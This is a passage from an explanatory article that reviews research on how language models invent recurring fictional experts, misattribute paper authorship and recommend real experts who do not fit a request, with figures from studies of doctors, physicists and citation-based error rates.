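| Fiction in OLMo 3's pretraining data | 4.0 |
| Fiction in OLMo 3's later training data | 52.7 |

Pretraining doesn't account for Elias. The later training data comes closer, but is still short by a factor of 46. Only 3,053 of its 78,958 stories contain any of the 11 words that Hamilton and Mimno found most typical of the models' stories, among them the three names and "lighthouse". The share of such stories rises during later training, from 3.0% in the example answers to 8.0% in the preference data (pairs of answers with the better one marked) and 10.9% in the final, reward-based stage. Perhaps these stages amplify a small number of approved stories. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which would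 leave the harmless lighthouse keeper, but they do not claim to know the cause.

Names can also pass from one model to another. Brzozowski and Chung began their study after finding the name "Dr. Elena Rodriguez" in models trained, using other researchers' methods, on text written by Claude Sonnet. Claude had used the name in training texts on five unrelated subjects, and the new models learned it from those texts. Developers now train models on a lot of model-written text, so one model's habit could spread to others.

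### One name on many websites

A skewed distribution is enough to put the same "expert" on websites whose owners have never heard of each other. Suppose that ten people each ask a model for an expert to put on a new website, and that the model answers Elena Vasquez 23% of the time, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did. The probability that she ends up on at least two of the ten sites is:

1 − 0.77¹⁰ − 10 × 0.23 × 0.77⁹ ≈ 0.71

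For a name that comes up once in 10,000 answers, the same probability is less than one in two million. Dr. Vasquez can appear on two unrelated sites without either copying the other, and a reader who finds the name on both may take the second as confirmation of the first.

Brzozowski and Chung searched the web for the names and found many such pages. A former Spanish-language site about volcanoes had acquired a team page, according to which Dr. Elena Vasquez had spent three months on the rim of Nyiragongo and Dr. Marcus Chen had observed eleven eruptions. A Toronto therapy practice listed an Elena Vasquez whose portrait came from a stock-photo service. Some website templates include her as a sample customer, so a site owner who forgets to replace the sample text publishes her name without using a language model. Both names appeared in 460 of the 515 search results for the pair, but the queries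 contained the names, so this proportion doesn't show how common such pages are.

Some of these people had a more serious role than filling a template. 404 Media's *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* describes a company that sold medical research as human work, though all of it was AI-generated, and listed Elena Vasquez as its founder and lead methodologist. She disappeared from the company's website after 404 Media reported on it. A false rumor about Alex Pretti, whom Border Patrol agents killed in January 2026, also relied on a statement from an "executive director Dr. Elena Vasquez". The fact-checking site Snopes reported that she does not exist.

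Brzozowski and Chung acknowledge that there are real people called Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. They say they found nobody who matched the name, field and employer together, and they can't rule out having mistaken a few real researchers for inventions. People also make up experts without using a model. A former employee of a London shop that supplied newspapers with quotations from experts told Press Gazette that staff knew some of the experts did not exist. A nonexistent expert in print is therefore weak evidence that a language model was used, unless models are known to repeat that name.

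### The Zenodo records

The largest set of such names came from Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN. Anyone with a free account can upload a paper there and receive a DOI, the permanent identifier that scholarly databases use. Brzozowski and Chung searched Zenodo for two journal titles, *Journal of Functional Materials* and *Journal of Computer Engineering*, and got 1,661 records. They judged six to be genuine papers from a similarly named journal and the other 1,655 to be fabricated, on three grounds:

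- Crossref, the registry that most academic publishers use, has no journal with either title. Websites under both names do publish papers, and one claims the serial number of a real Chinese journal.
- The records give publication dates between 2020 and 2023, but DataCite, which registers Zenodo's DOIs, received 99% of them in March and April 2026.
- None of the records links to a publisher's version of the paper, as authors' copies of published papers normally do.

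Uploaders choose the publication date themselves, while DataCite's server sets the registration date and nobody can alter it afterward. The gap alone wouldn't prove backdating, because an honest author might upload a 2021 paper in 2026. It is convincing here because no genuine journal seems to have published the papers, and because they arrived at a rate of more than 25 a day for two months after one or two a month through 2025. (The monthly counts of 991 and 666 add up to slightly more than 1,655, an error too small to matter.)

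It is harder to establish that a language model supplied the authors' names. Elena Vasquez is the most frequent, with 77 papers, or under 5% of the 1,655 records. Liam Chen has 74 and Sofia Jensen 48, and neither name recurred in the tests of the models. Brzozowski and Chung say they found Vasquez at the top without searching for her, but this is only half true, because they chose the two journals whose titles had appeared on papers by names they were already tracking. The records are good evidence of mass fabrication, probably automated, and Vasquez's presence suggests that a model helped. But the total includes papers credited to names that the tests had not identified.

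As of May 2026, Semantic Scholar had indexed none of these records, though any database that collects DOIs from DataCite could take them in.

Findings from ResearchGate, a social network for academics, require more caution. Brzozowski and Chung collected 436 publication pages there with the recurring names. One profile, verified through a university email address, listed 35 papers on subjects from oil refining to radiography. The papers had no citations, and their co-authors included Elena Vasquez and Aris Thorne. The number of pages that combined two of the recurring surnames rose to 62 a month in April 2026, compared with 2 to 11 for comparable surnames such as Ramirez and Weber. But the searches for the recurring surnames covered up to three pages of Google results and those for the comparison surnames only one, so part of the difference comes from the method.

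The paper also proposes that upload dates on ResearchGate can reveal when a given model was in use, but its own data count against this. All six surnames became more common in December 2025, whichever company's model they came from, and one paper with Vasquez and Thorne as co-authors dates from October 2024, seven months before Claude Sonnet 4 was released.

### Requests for real people

Every prompt in *The Ghost Couple* asked for fictional people, so the 93% for Aris Thorne is not a hallucination rate. Someone who asks for a real volcanologist might get a real one, an invented one or a refusal, and the test doesn't measure how often each would happen.

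In *Remembering Unequally*, Kalhor and Mashhadi (2025) asked DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and Mixtral 8x7B, without web search, for the co-authors of 1,596 real researchers. Some answers included a statement that the model had no information but still listed stock names, such as John Doe and Jane Smith, or Emily Carter, James Rivera, Sophia Lee and Michael Chen. Most of these answers labelled the names as hypothetical. In one Llama answer, the words "based on available data" came before a long list, and the statement that the data was simulated came only at the end. Kalhor and Mashhadi removed these answers before scoring, so their results don't show how often such answers occurred. Because the disclaimers are outside the lists, they are lost when someone copies only the names.

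The best evidence on newer models comes from a study of doctor recommendations, *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets*. In August 2026, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) asked two models for primary care doctors in the 100 largest US metropolitan areas. They tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, and GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-tier commercial model, which they ran with and without web search. They then looked up every name in Medicare's national file of clinicians.

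| Model | Names that match a clinician in the city | Matched clinicians who work in primary care |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 4% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, no search | 10.8% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, with search | 63.9% | 97.9% |

The second column of figures checks whether the matches could be coincidental. In the file as a whole, 13.5% of clinicians work in primary care, and the share was no higher among those who matched gpt-oss-120b's answers. The model had apparently produced common names, some of which happened to belong to a local cardiologist or physical therapist. Terra without search recalled some real doctors, but they made up only about a tenth of its recommendations. The rest looked just as complete, and unmatched entries often included a street address.

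The main test missed real doctors in the suburbs, but including them raised Terra's score without search only to 12.9%. In a sample of unmatched names from those answers, 54% were missing from the national file, which suggests that the file lacks about 48% of all the doctors Terra named without search. This probably overstates how many doctors Terra invented. The same calculation gives about 20% for answers with search, and since those names presumably came from web pages, many must be real doctors whom the file omits or lists differently.

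Name matching can also make invented experts look real. The remaining 46% of the unmatched names belonged to a clinician in another city, but that may be a coincidence. When Ibrahim and Zaki randomly recombined the first names and surnames from gpt-oss-120b's answers, 69% of the resulting names belonged to somebody in the file, compared with 80% of the names the model actually gave. If the only test were whether a name exists somewhere in the country, gpt-oss-120b would beat Terra without search, 80% to about 52%, even though hardly any of its recommendations were genuine.

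This makes older results harder to interpret. For *Accuracy and Bias in Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Recommendations for Oculoplastic Surgeons* (2024), Parikh, Oca and colleagues asked three chatbots in April 2023 for eyelid surgeons in the 20 largest US cities. They classed 34 of the 672 suggestions (5%) as nonexistent and 87 as in the wrong city. Some of those 87 could be invented names that happened to match a real doctor elsewhere. The two studies differ in their checks, cities and specialties, and one of the three early chatbots, Bing, could search the web, so the low figure for nonexistence doesn't show that chatbots have become worse since 2023.

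Results also differ between products. Gazan, Emrich and colleagues (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Direct Patients Towards a Complaint-Specific Provider?*, asked chatbots about back, shoulder and hand complaints in two small American communities that the researchers knew well. DeepSeek invented five of the ten doctors it named. ChatGPT named 17 doctors and Gemini 21, all of them real, though 12 of Gemini's were in the wrong specialty. The samples are tiny, and ChatGPT's result is compatible with a true invention rate of up to 18%.

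Models seem much more likely to name real experts when those experts are well known. In the physics audit described earlier, even Gemma 3 12B, a far smaller model than gpt-oss-120b, gave names that matched a published physicist 68% of the time. Thousands of pages discuss famous physicists, while a family doctor in a mid-sized city may appear only on a clinic's website and in a few directories. The wording of the request also matters. Ibrahim and Zaki added a sentence asking for a numbered list with each doctor's full name and practice, because otherwise the models often named only clinics. Their results apply only to requests in that form.

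The closest earlier work that Ibrahim and Zaki identify also concerns surgeons. Doctors are convenient to study because official files list them, but no comparable file lists people who could review a scientific paper or speak to a reporter. It is therefore much less certain how often current models invent peer reviewers, lawyers or journalists' sources, and the rates for doctors may not apply to these groups.

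### When the same name comes back

People often check a chatbot by asking again and trusting whatever stays the same. This works when wrong answers vary, as they did with the three titles for Adam Tauman Kalai's dissertation, but not when the model keeps repeating one invented name. If a model knows nobody who fits a request and produces a given invented name with probability q each time, the probability of getting that name in all five of five separate runs is q⁵. At q = 0.05 this is about one in three million, but at q = 0.93, the rate for Aris Thorne, it is 70%, and Marcus Chen would have passed a test of 100 repetitions.

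Those high rates come from requests for fiction, and the studies of doctors don't report how often the same invented doctor returned. The evidence therefore shows that consistency checks could fail in this way, but not how often they do.

Asking a different company's model is a better check, but the two answers may not be independent. In Hamilton and Mimno's study, models from four developers used much the same small set of names. A web search can also mislead, because Dr. Vasquez now has a team page and a list of publications. Michał Brzozowski told 404 Media that pages with these names are also entering the training data of new models, which will make it harder to trace a name to the model that produced it. A more useful check is to contact the institution where the expert supposedly works, using contact details found outside the chatbot's answer.

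## Real people credited with work that is not theirs

A call to Murray State University would have confirmed that Howard Whiteman works there, but not that he said what the summer supplement quoted. To catch a misattribution, a checker needs a record of who did what. Nobody keeps such a record of remarks to reporters, but databases show who wrote many millions of scientific papers. The best evidence on how often models credit the wrong people therefore comes from asking them who wrote a paper.

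### Error falls as citations rise

Zhong and colleagues began with about 10 million records drawn at random from an open catalog of scholarly works. They removed books, patents, non-English titles and doubtful records, which left 1.92 million papers published up to 2019. Most of these papers are obscure, with a median of seven citations, and 37% have two or fewer.

Because a simple random sample would have contained hardly any famous papers, the researchers sorted the papers into 13 bins, from 0–2 citations to 4,097 or more, with most bins twice as wide as the one before. They sampled up to 100 papers from each bin in each of eight fields: medicine, biology, chemistry, computer science, psychology, physics, materials science and mathematics. The top bins had too few papers, so the sample has 9,108 instead of 10,400.

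Each model received a paper's title and year and had to return only the authors' names. On papers with 0–2 citations, the author-list error (wrong names plus missed authors, as a share of all the names involved) was above 0.98 for all three models. On the most cited papers, it was 0.36 for both GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 0.17 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table instead shows the share of returned names that were wrong, averaged over the three models.

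| Citations | Share of the 1.92 million papers | Share of names that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 36.9% | 98% |
| 17–32 | 12.9% | 94% |
| 129–256 | 2.9% | 86% |
| 513–1,024 | 0.3% | 70% |
| 2,049–4,096 | 0.03% | 48% |
| 4,097 or more | 0.01% | 24% |

Since some of the wrong names may belong to nobody, these figures are a ceiling on misattribution in the strict sense.

The sample also makes the models look more accurate than they would on ordinary papers, because it contains so many famous ones. GPT-4o's average error in the sample was 0.91. Weighting each bin by the number of papers it holds raises that to about 0.97. The paper describes its most cited group as the top 1%, but that group is 178 papers out of 1.92 million, or roughly one in 11,000. A paper reaches the actual top 1% with a few hundred citations, and at that level GPT-4o's error was still about 0.87.

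Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest of the three models, had less than half of GPT-4o's error on the most cited papers but almost the same error on the least cited. The improvement was therefore mainly on papers that were already easy.

The pattern held in all eight fields. GPT-4o's error was highest in materials science (0.97) and chemistry (0.96) and lowest in physics (0.85) and computer science (0.87). Longer author lists don't explain the differences, since medical papers in the sample averaged more authors than materials science papers but had a lower error. One plausible explanation, which Zhong and colleagues suggest but did not test, is that computer scientists post their papers openly and discuss them widely online, while much of materials science is behind paywalls.

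They also fitted a regression that takes account of the field, year, title length and number of authors. In it, each doubling of a paper's citations lowers the odds of error by 34 to 36%, where:

Odds of error = error / (1 − error)

An error of 0.98 means odds of 49 to 1. Doubling a paper's citations cuts those odds by 35%, to about 32 to 1, which is still an error of 0.97. The same cut lowers an error of 0.50 to 0.39. Doubling citations therefore makes a large difference for a well-known paper but almost no visible difference for an obscure one.

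### Citations as a stand-in for prevalence

The proposed explanation is prevalence, meaning how often a paper's authors appear in a model's training data. Zhong and colleagues could not count this because companies do not publish their training data, so they used citations instead. They checked this substitute in two ways on about 6,000 papers.

First, they counted Google results for each title together with its authors. After they dropped the highest fifth of counts in each citation bin, papers with more than 4,096 citations averaged 282 results. But the average stayed between 2.7 and 3.4 in every bin up to 128 citations, and those bins hold 96% of all papers. Citation counts therefore separate famous papers from the rest but are a poor measure of how visible the rest are. The models' errors follow a similar pattern. The share of wrong names falls only from 98% to 90% over those same bins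 and then drops steeply, as one would expect if prevalence were the cause.

Second, they searched two open collections of training text for the title and the first author. In the larger collection, papers with 0–2 citations averaged 0.02 matches, and the most cited papers averaged 661. The match count depends heavily on capitalization. Capitalizing every word of the title, as many reference lists do, cut the 661 to 18. In every citation group except the highest, the typical paper had no matches.

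The citation counts also date from September 2025, so they may include many citations that a paper gained after a model's training ended. The broad link between fame and accuracy is still too strong and too regular to be an accident of measurement, but nobody can tell from these results how many times a model must see a fact to learn it.

### First authors, later authors and extra authors

When GPT-4o got at least one author right, it still missed the paper's first author 42% of the time and the tenth author 71% of the time. It named last authors, who lead the laboratory in many fields, no more often than others near the end of the list. Names later in the model's own answer were also more likely to be wrong, with the first name wrong in 34% of these answers and the tenth in 76%. For DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the error rate rose from a little over 20% for the first name to about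 56% for the tenth.

Part of this slope comes from how the comparison works. If a paper has one author and the answer contains at least one correct name, the first author is correct by definition. Only papers with large teams have a tenth author, so the tenth position is measured on a different set of papers than the first. Still, the slope is steep enough that a reader should trust the first name in an answer more than the fifth.

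Models also add authors. When asked about a single-author paper, they gave 2.5 names on average, of which 2.3 were wrong. For papers with 11 or more authors, they gave 10.0 names, of which 7.0 were wrong. The number of names also varied with the usual team size in the field. For single-author papers, models gave an average of 3.1 names in medicine, where large teams are normal, and 2.1 in mathematics. The prompt may have encouraged the extra names, because its six worked examples listed almost five authors on average, although two of the six had only one.

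Judging by surnames, the wrongly added names also had about the same mix of origins as the names in the dataset. Chinese names made up 17.3% of the wrong names and 16.2% of the dataset, and the other groups were about as close.

In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) had GPT-4.1 recommend five papers on each of 20 topics in computer science. Of the 100 references, 15 were fully correct, 17 matched no known paper, and 68 described a real paper with some details wrong. For example, Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer wrote *Switch Transformers*, a well-known paper on very large models. GPT-4.1 listed Shazeer first, left out Fedus and Zoph, and added several people who were not authors, among them He, Strope and Wu. It also credited a survey of self-supervised learning by Liu and six colleagues to five other people.

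Like the larger study, Niimi found that models name the first author more accurately than the others. Accuracy for titles and first authors rose steadily with citations from a low level, while the rest of the author list was almost never right until a paper had about 1,000 citations. Niimi's explanation is that web pages often mention a paper by its title and first author, and only reference lists name every author.

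Niimi also proposes a threshold of 1,248 citations, beyond which GPT-4.1 reproduces a record nearly word for word. This is the lowest citation count among the near-perfect records, so it depends on a single paper. An earlier report on the project, *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025), put the figure at about 1,000. Author lists are more likely to be correct for famous papers, but no number of citations in these data guarantees it. The faulty records include those for *Switch Transformers*, which had 3,143 citations, and for another paper with 19,612.

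### Would a model pick out the right authors?

A model might give the wrong authors because it never learned the right ones, in which case more training text could help. It might also have learned something about the right authors that it fails to produce when asked, and then a better way of asking might be enough.

Zhong and colleagues tested this by turning the question into a multiple-choice test for GPT-4o. Each of the 9,108 papers came with four author lists of equal length: the true one and three made of names picked at random from the same field. Guessing would be right a quarter of the time, so they corrected the score for chance:

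Corrected score = (share correct − 0.25) / 0.75

A score of 0 means no better than guessing, and 1 means always right. For papers with 0–2 citations, GPT-4o scored 0.79, meaning it chose correctly 84% of the time. When it had to name the same papers' authors itself, it got almost none right. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the failures mainly reflect difficulty recalling knowledge stored in the model's weights, not a lack of that knowledge.

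But the true list could look right for other reasons. Four names taken at random from all of medicine will seldom look like a team, because they may come from several countries, while a real group often comes from one. The model might also associate one of the true authors with the topic from other papers, without having learned anything about this one. The researchers recognized part of this problem and ran two harder versions of the test. In the first, each false list was the true list with one author replaced by somebody else from the field. In the second, the first author stayed and the replacement was one of that person's real collaborators, so every option was a believable team.

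| Citations | Names recalled without options | Random teams | One name replaced from the field | One name replaced by a collaborator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| 17–32 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| 129–256 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| 1,025–2,048 | 0.27 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 4,097 or more | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The first column is 1 minus the author-list error, and the others are corrected scores.

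Replacing one name from the field hardly changed the result, which looks reassuring. Unfortunately, this version gives away the answer in a new way. Suppose that Adams, Baker and Chen wrote a paper. The options might then be:

- Adams, Baker, Chen
- Adams, Baker, Ortiz
- Adams, Novak, Chen
- Silva, Baker, Chen

Each true author appears three times and each of the others once, so anyone can find the right list by counting. Exam writers know this clue well. *Test-Wise Clues to Avoid* (2020), a handout from NCCPA, which certifies physician assistants in the US, calls it convergence and advises writers to remove the repeated terms. The collaborator version has the same weakness for most papers with three or more authors, but not for papers with a single author, because their options share no names.

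Language models can use hints of this general kind. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four models the answer options of three multiple-choice tests without the questions. In 11 of 12 cases, the models did better than always choosing the most common answer, by up to 33 percentage points. Newer tests have the problem too. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), a model answered 51% of the items correctly on a ten-option test about images without seeing the image or the question. The same paper cautions that a model that can use such shortcuts doesn't necessarily do so when it also sees the question.

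Counting cannot fully explain these results, because GPT-4o scored just as well on the random teams, which shared no names. If it had relied on counting in the other two versions, it should have done about equally well on both for teams of three or more. Instead, the score for the least cited papers fell from 0.78 to 0.53 when the replacements were collaborators. The score also rose with citations, which counting alone would not predict. GPT-4o therefore seems to use some real information about the authors even for obscure papers, though it is unclear how much of the 0.53 this explains. A simple control would resolve much of that uncertainty by showing GPT-4o the four lists without the title and measuring how often it still picks the true one.

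Even a clean result would leave a second doubt, which is whether the model has stored who wrote a paper or is making a good guess from other information. In the larger collection of training text, a search for title and first author matched only a handful of the 499 papers with 0–2 citations. The search misses many real appearances, so this doesn't prove that the other papers were absent. But if a model never saw a paper, it can't have stored who wrote it. It could still have learned from other papers that Baker and Chen work together on liver disease, and that would be enough to choose the list with their names for a paper about the liver.

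### Support from newer models

Another study also supports the idea that recall is the bottleneck. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the point where the fact appears and had it supply what came next, either by continuing the text or by answering a question. To see whether it could recall the fact, they asked four ordinary questions without that text, two that followed the order of the article and two that reversed it.

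The strongest models had stored 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26 to 34% of them directly. Direct recall failed most often for rare facts. For Gemini 3 Pro, storage fell from 99.5% for facts from the most visited pages to 94.5% for facts from the least visited, while recall fell from 84.6% to 63.3%. Letting the models think before answering recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

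The gap is wider because the standard for recall was stricter. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as recalled only if it passed all four questions. A page in Wikipedia's least visited fifth is also far better known than a paper that nobody cites. Reasoning before answering does not seem to have helped with obscure papers, since DeepSeek-R1 does this and its error on papers with 0–2 citations was still above 0.98. Failed recall probably explains many errors about moderately known papers, but missing knowledge remains a serious possible explanation for errors about the least known ones.

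Calderon and colleagues found that models did worse when a question reversed the order in which the text presents a fact, which may bear directly on authorship. GPT-5 recalled 83% of its stored facts in the original order and 74% in reverse, while multiple-choice questions showed no such disadvantage. Reference lists put the authors before the title, so asking who wrote a given paper reverses that order, although a paper's own first page has the title first. Nobody seems to have tested whether models do better when given the authors and asked for the title.

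### A signal before the first name

If fame determines accuracy, a trace of that fame might exist inside the model before the answer begins. For each token, a model computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers from which it derives the next token. Companies don't expose the hidden states of their commercial models, so Zhong and colleagues used two open-weight models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and trained a probe, a simple linear formula, to predict the paper's citation count from it. They always tested the probe on papers that were not used to train it.

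The probe explained 62% of the variation in the logarithm of citation counts for Qwen and 59% for Mistral. A formula based on field, year, title length and number of authors explained 4%, and one based on the title's wording explained 13%. When the researchers shuffled the citation counts among the papers, the probe explained none of the variation, so it was not just fitting noise.

They infer that the hidden state reflects familiarity with the particular paper and not just a popular topic. This goes slightly beyond the evidence. The model had only the title and year, but a model with 32 billion weights can extract far more information from a title than the simple text statistics in the comparison. It might predict that a title like "A survey of ..." will attract citations without having seen the paper in training.

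Papers that the probe rated as more prevalent had modestly lower errors. For Qwen, the error was 0.99 in the lowest-rated tenth and 0.84 in the highest. In a statistical breakdown, this internal signal accounts for 67% of the link between citations and error in Qwen and 52% in Mistral. The breakdown is based on correlations, so it cannot show that the signal causes the errors.

To investigate the cause, the researchers changed the models' hidden state while they were answering. For each model, they took the average state for papers it had attributed correctly, subtracted the average for papers it had got wrong, and pushed the state in the opposite direction. They did this on 50 papers that the model normally handled well.

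| Model | Error without a push | Error with the push | Error with a random push of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 10% | 70% | 30–48% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 36% | 82% | 48–52% |

Random pushes of the same size also raised the error, and at least tripled it for Qwen, so only part of the rise from 10% to 70% comes from the chosen direction, though that part is still substantial. A push along the probe's own direction, which comes from citations and not from the models' mistakes, also raised the error, to 58% and 64%. Pushing the other way did not help the models with papers they had got wrong. This is some evidence against the view that the models have the right names stored, though a crude push might fail to retrieve them even if they do.

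The hidden states also carry some information about whether individual names are right. Another probe, applied at the end of each name a model had written, could rank a right name and a wrong one correctly about 81% of the time. Such a check is useful because more than 97% of the names the two models produced were wrong.

### When the model cannot decline

All these error rates come from models that answered without looking anything up, under a prompt that demanded only names. In ordinary use, a chatbot can search for the paper, and the first page it finds usually lists the authors. It can also say that it doesn't know. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge both points and leave open how many of the errors would become refusals if the prompt allowed them. An error of 0.98 therefore doesn't measure how likely a user who asks about an obscure paper is to get false authors.

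The demand is realistic in some settings. Software that fills in a bibliography often requires an entry in every field, and a student may insist on an answer. In a test on 1,004 papers, changing the tone of the request did not improve DeepSeek-R1's performance, whether the prompt appealed to care for a researcher's learning or told the model to answer as a seasoned expert.

### Co-authors from a single name

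Someone looking for an expert may ask a model who a given researcher works with. A wrong answer credits a real person with a collaboration that never happened. Kalhor and Mashhadi's study of co-author lists, also cited in the discussion of invented names, measured how well three models answer this question. The researchers chose ten disciplines and eight world regions, and for each combination picked ten people from the top quarter by citations and ten from the bottom quarter, all with more than 100 citations. The prompt gave the person's name and field and asked for co-authors, up to the number listed on Google Scholar.

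Their measure resembles recall:

Co-author score = true co-authors whose surname matches a name in the answer / true co-authors

The score doesn't penalize extra names, so a model can score well while also naming many people who never worked with the researcher. The matching is also loose, since two surnames match if their spelling is more than 60% similar, as with Martin and Marino. OpenAlex lists 172 co-authors per researcher on average and Google Scholar about 15. When Kalhor and Mashhadi compare answers with OpenAlex, they look for matches in the longer list but divide by the smaller of the two counts. This helps explain why DeepSeek R1 scored 0.70 for highly cited researchers against OpenAlex and only 0.21 against Google Scholar.

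They repeated the scoring with stricter matching, and the scores against OpenAlex fell sharply.

| Model | Highly cited, 60% match | Less cited, 60% match | Highly cited, 90% match | Less cited, 90% match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

Highly cited researchers have an advantage whichever threshold or database is used. Kalhor and Mashhadi estimate it at about a factor of two, but for DeepSeek R1 it is more than three under the stricter matching rule. Chance matches probably reduce the measured difference under the loose rule, because they raise low scores proportionally more than high ones. Removing answers that the databases did not support may reduce it further, if those answers were mostly about less cited people.

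The results by discipline and region are less settled. In the abstract of their study, published in *EPJ Data Science* in April 2026, Kalhor and Mashhadi write that the models treat famous and less famous researchers more evenly in clinical medicine and parts of Africa. For DeepSeek R1, this is true of clinical medicine and Sub-Saharan Africa only when Google Scholar is the reference. With OpenAlex, its gap was significant in every discipline and region. Mixtral's gap in North Africa was likewise significant with OpenAlex but not with Google Scholar. Llama 4 Scout showed a significant gap in Sub-Saharan Africa with both databases. Its gap was widest in East and Southeast Asia, while DeepSeek R1's was widest in North America.

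Each region has at most 100 researchers on either side of the comparison, and each discipline at most 80, so a real gap could easily fail to reach statistical significance. A small gap can also arise because a model does badly with a region's most prominent scientists, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the model does well with less-cited ones.

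## Real experts who do not fit the request, and rankings without a basis

A list of ten real people, each credited with the right work, is still useless if none of them fits the request. Most of the evidence on this problem comes from three audits that share the title *Whose Name Comes Up?* The physics audit by Espín-Noboa and Méndez, which supplied several of the examples above, was the second. Lisette Espín-Noboa, of the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna, worked on all three. The audits cover only models released by the end of 2025, so they don't show how the newest ones perform.

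### Real physicists from the wrong decade

In the first audit, *Whose Name Comes Up? Auditing LLM-Based Scholar Recommendations*, Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025) tested six open-weight models from 2023 and 2024. Starting in December 2024, they sent each model the same requests three times a day for 31 days, at temperature 0. They looked up the recommended names in the records of the American Physical Society (APS), which cover 468,090 authors.

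Some requests were general, such as those for the 5 or the 100 most influential physicists. Others specified a field (condensed matter, the largest APS field, or physics education research, the smallest), a period of activity (1950–1960 or 2000–2010), or a career stage (early-career or senior). The rest were for "statistical twins" of a given person.

For general requests, and for those about a field or a decade, most models named real physicists more than 80% of the time. The conditions were much harder to meet. These are the results for the 1950s:

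| Model | Names that exist | Names active in the 1950s |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 54% |
| Llama 3 70B | 92% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95% | 52% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 90% | 62% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90% | 70% |

Every name from Llama 3 8B belonged to a published physicist, but almost three quarters of them failed the check for the requested decade. That check may be stricter than the request. Barolo and colleagues describe it as confirming that the requested period falls within a person's years of publication, which, taken literally, would reject somebody whose first paper came out in 1953. The second audit accepted anyone with a publication in the decade, and its models scored between 67% and 84%.

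The models had even more trouble with career stage. Barolo and colleagues measured it both by the span between a person's first and last publications and by the time since the first one. When Llama 3 8B was asked for early-career physicists, 68% of its names passed by the first measure and only 10% by the second. Most of the names that failed the second measure belonged to people who had published for ten years or less but had started more than ten years ago, some of whom had presumably left physics. For the same request, none of the names from Llama 3 70B, a model almost nine times the size, passed by either measure, and only one in ten matched a physicist at all.

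The four models that answered both early-career and senior requests averaged between 31% and 73% correct across the two, by the more generous measure. The results were lopsided between the two groups, and for senior physicists alone the same models scored between 50% and 77%.

The field requests also asked for the DOI of an APS paper by each expert, as proof that the person belonged on the list. About 95% of the DOIs from Llama 3 8B led to real papers, but practically none led to a paper by the named person in the requested field. The highest share that did was 28%, from Llama 3 70B on condensed matter. Gemma 2 9B gave the same DOI for every expert in physics education, and it doesn't match any existing paper.

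The DOIs Mixtral gave for condensed matter began with 10.1103, and those for physics education began with 10.1119. The first part of a DOI identifies the publisher, so it recurs across thousands of papers and a model can easily learn it, but the rest is close to arbitrary. A working DOI beside a real name is therefore poor evidence that the person wrote the paper.

Llama 3.1 8B also repeated names in long lists. When it was asked for 100 physicists, only 41% of the entries on its lists were distinct names.

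### What model size and reasoning change

Espín-Noboa and Méndez repeated most of this with 22 models in late 2025 and early 2026. They first tried seven temperatures on each model and kept the setting that produced the most accurate usable lists, so the scores are close to the models' best for these prompts.

The table gives averages across the models.

| Request | Names that exist | Names that meet the condition |
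|---|---|---|
| Physicists of the 1950s | 97% | 77% |
| Physicists of the 2000s | 89% | 77% |
| Senior physicists | 90% | 80% |
| Condensed matter | 90% | 59% |
| Physics education research | 82% | 48% |
| Early-career physicists | 73% | 15% |

Almost every model scored between 0.42 and 0.56 for seniority overall, about what a model gets if it answers requests for senior physicists correctly and requests for young ones incorrectly. GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.81, but more than half of its runs produced no usable list. It may have been better at the task, or nearly all of its usable lists may have answered requests for senior physicists, in which case it would score around 0.8 even if it could not find younger ones.

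Larger models were not reliably better at naming real people. Qwen3 8B did so 87% of the time, compared with 69% for Qwen3 235B. This difference may not be due to size alone, because the smaller model wrote out its reasoning before answering and the larger one did not. Larger models did return usable lists more often, with fewer repeated names.

Reasoning models named real physicists more often, but they also declined more often or returned output the program couldn't read. DeepSeek V3.1 had the highest score for existence, at 93%, with usable lists in 65% of runs. Mistral Small 3.2, which doesn't reason before answering, scored 83% and almost always returned a list. Because the accuracy score excludes failed runs, part of the reasoning models' advantage may come from leaving out the hardest requests. Espín-Noboa and Méndez treat all these group comparisons as regularities, not causes, which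 seems right, since any two models differ in many ways.

A higher temperature made most open models less accurate and their lists less stable. The names changed, but the mix of people stayed much the same. The best temperature ranged from 0 for several models to 1.5 for Mistral Medium 3, so always using zero would not suit all of them.

### Asking for diversity, or for a web search

Users can also ask for a different mix of people. Espín-Noboa and Méndez added such instructions to the request for 100 experts. They used software to infer gender and ethnicity from names, which are only a rough guide to either.

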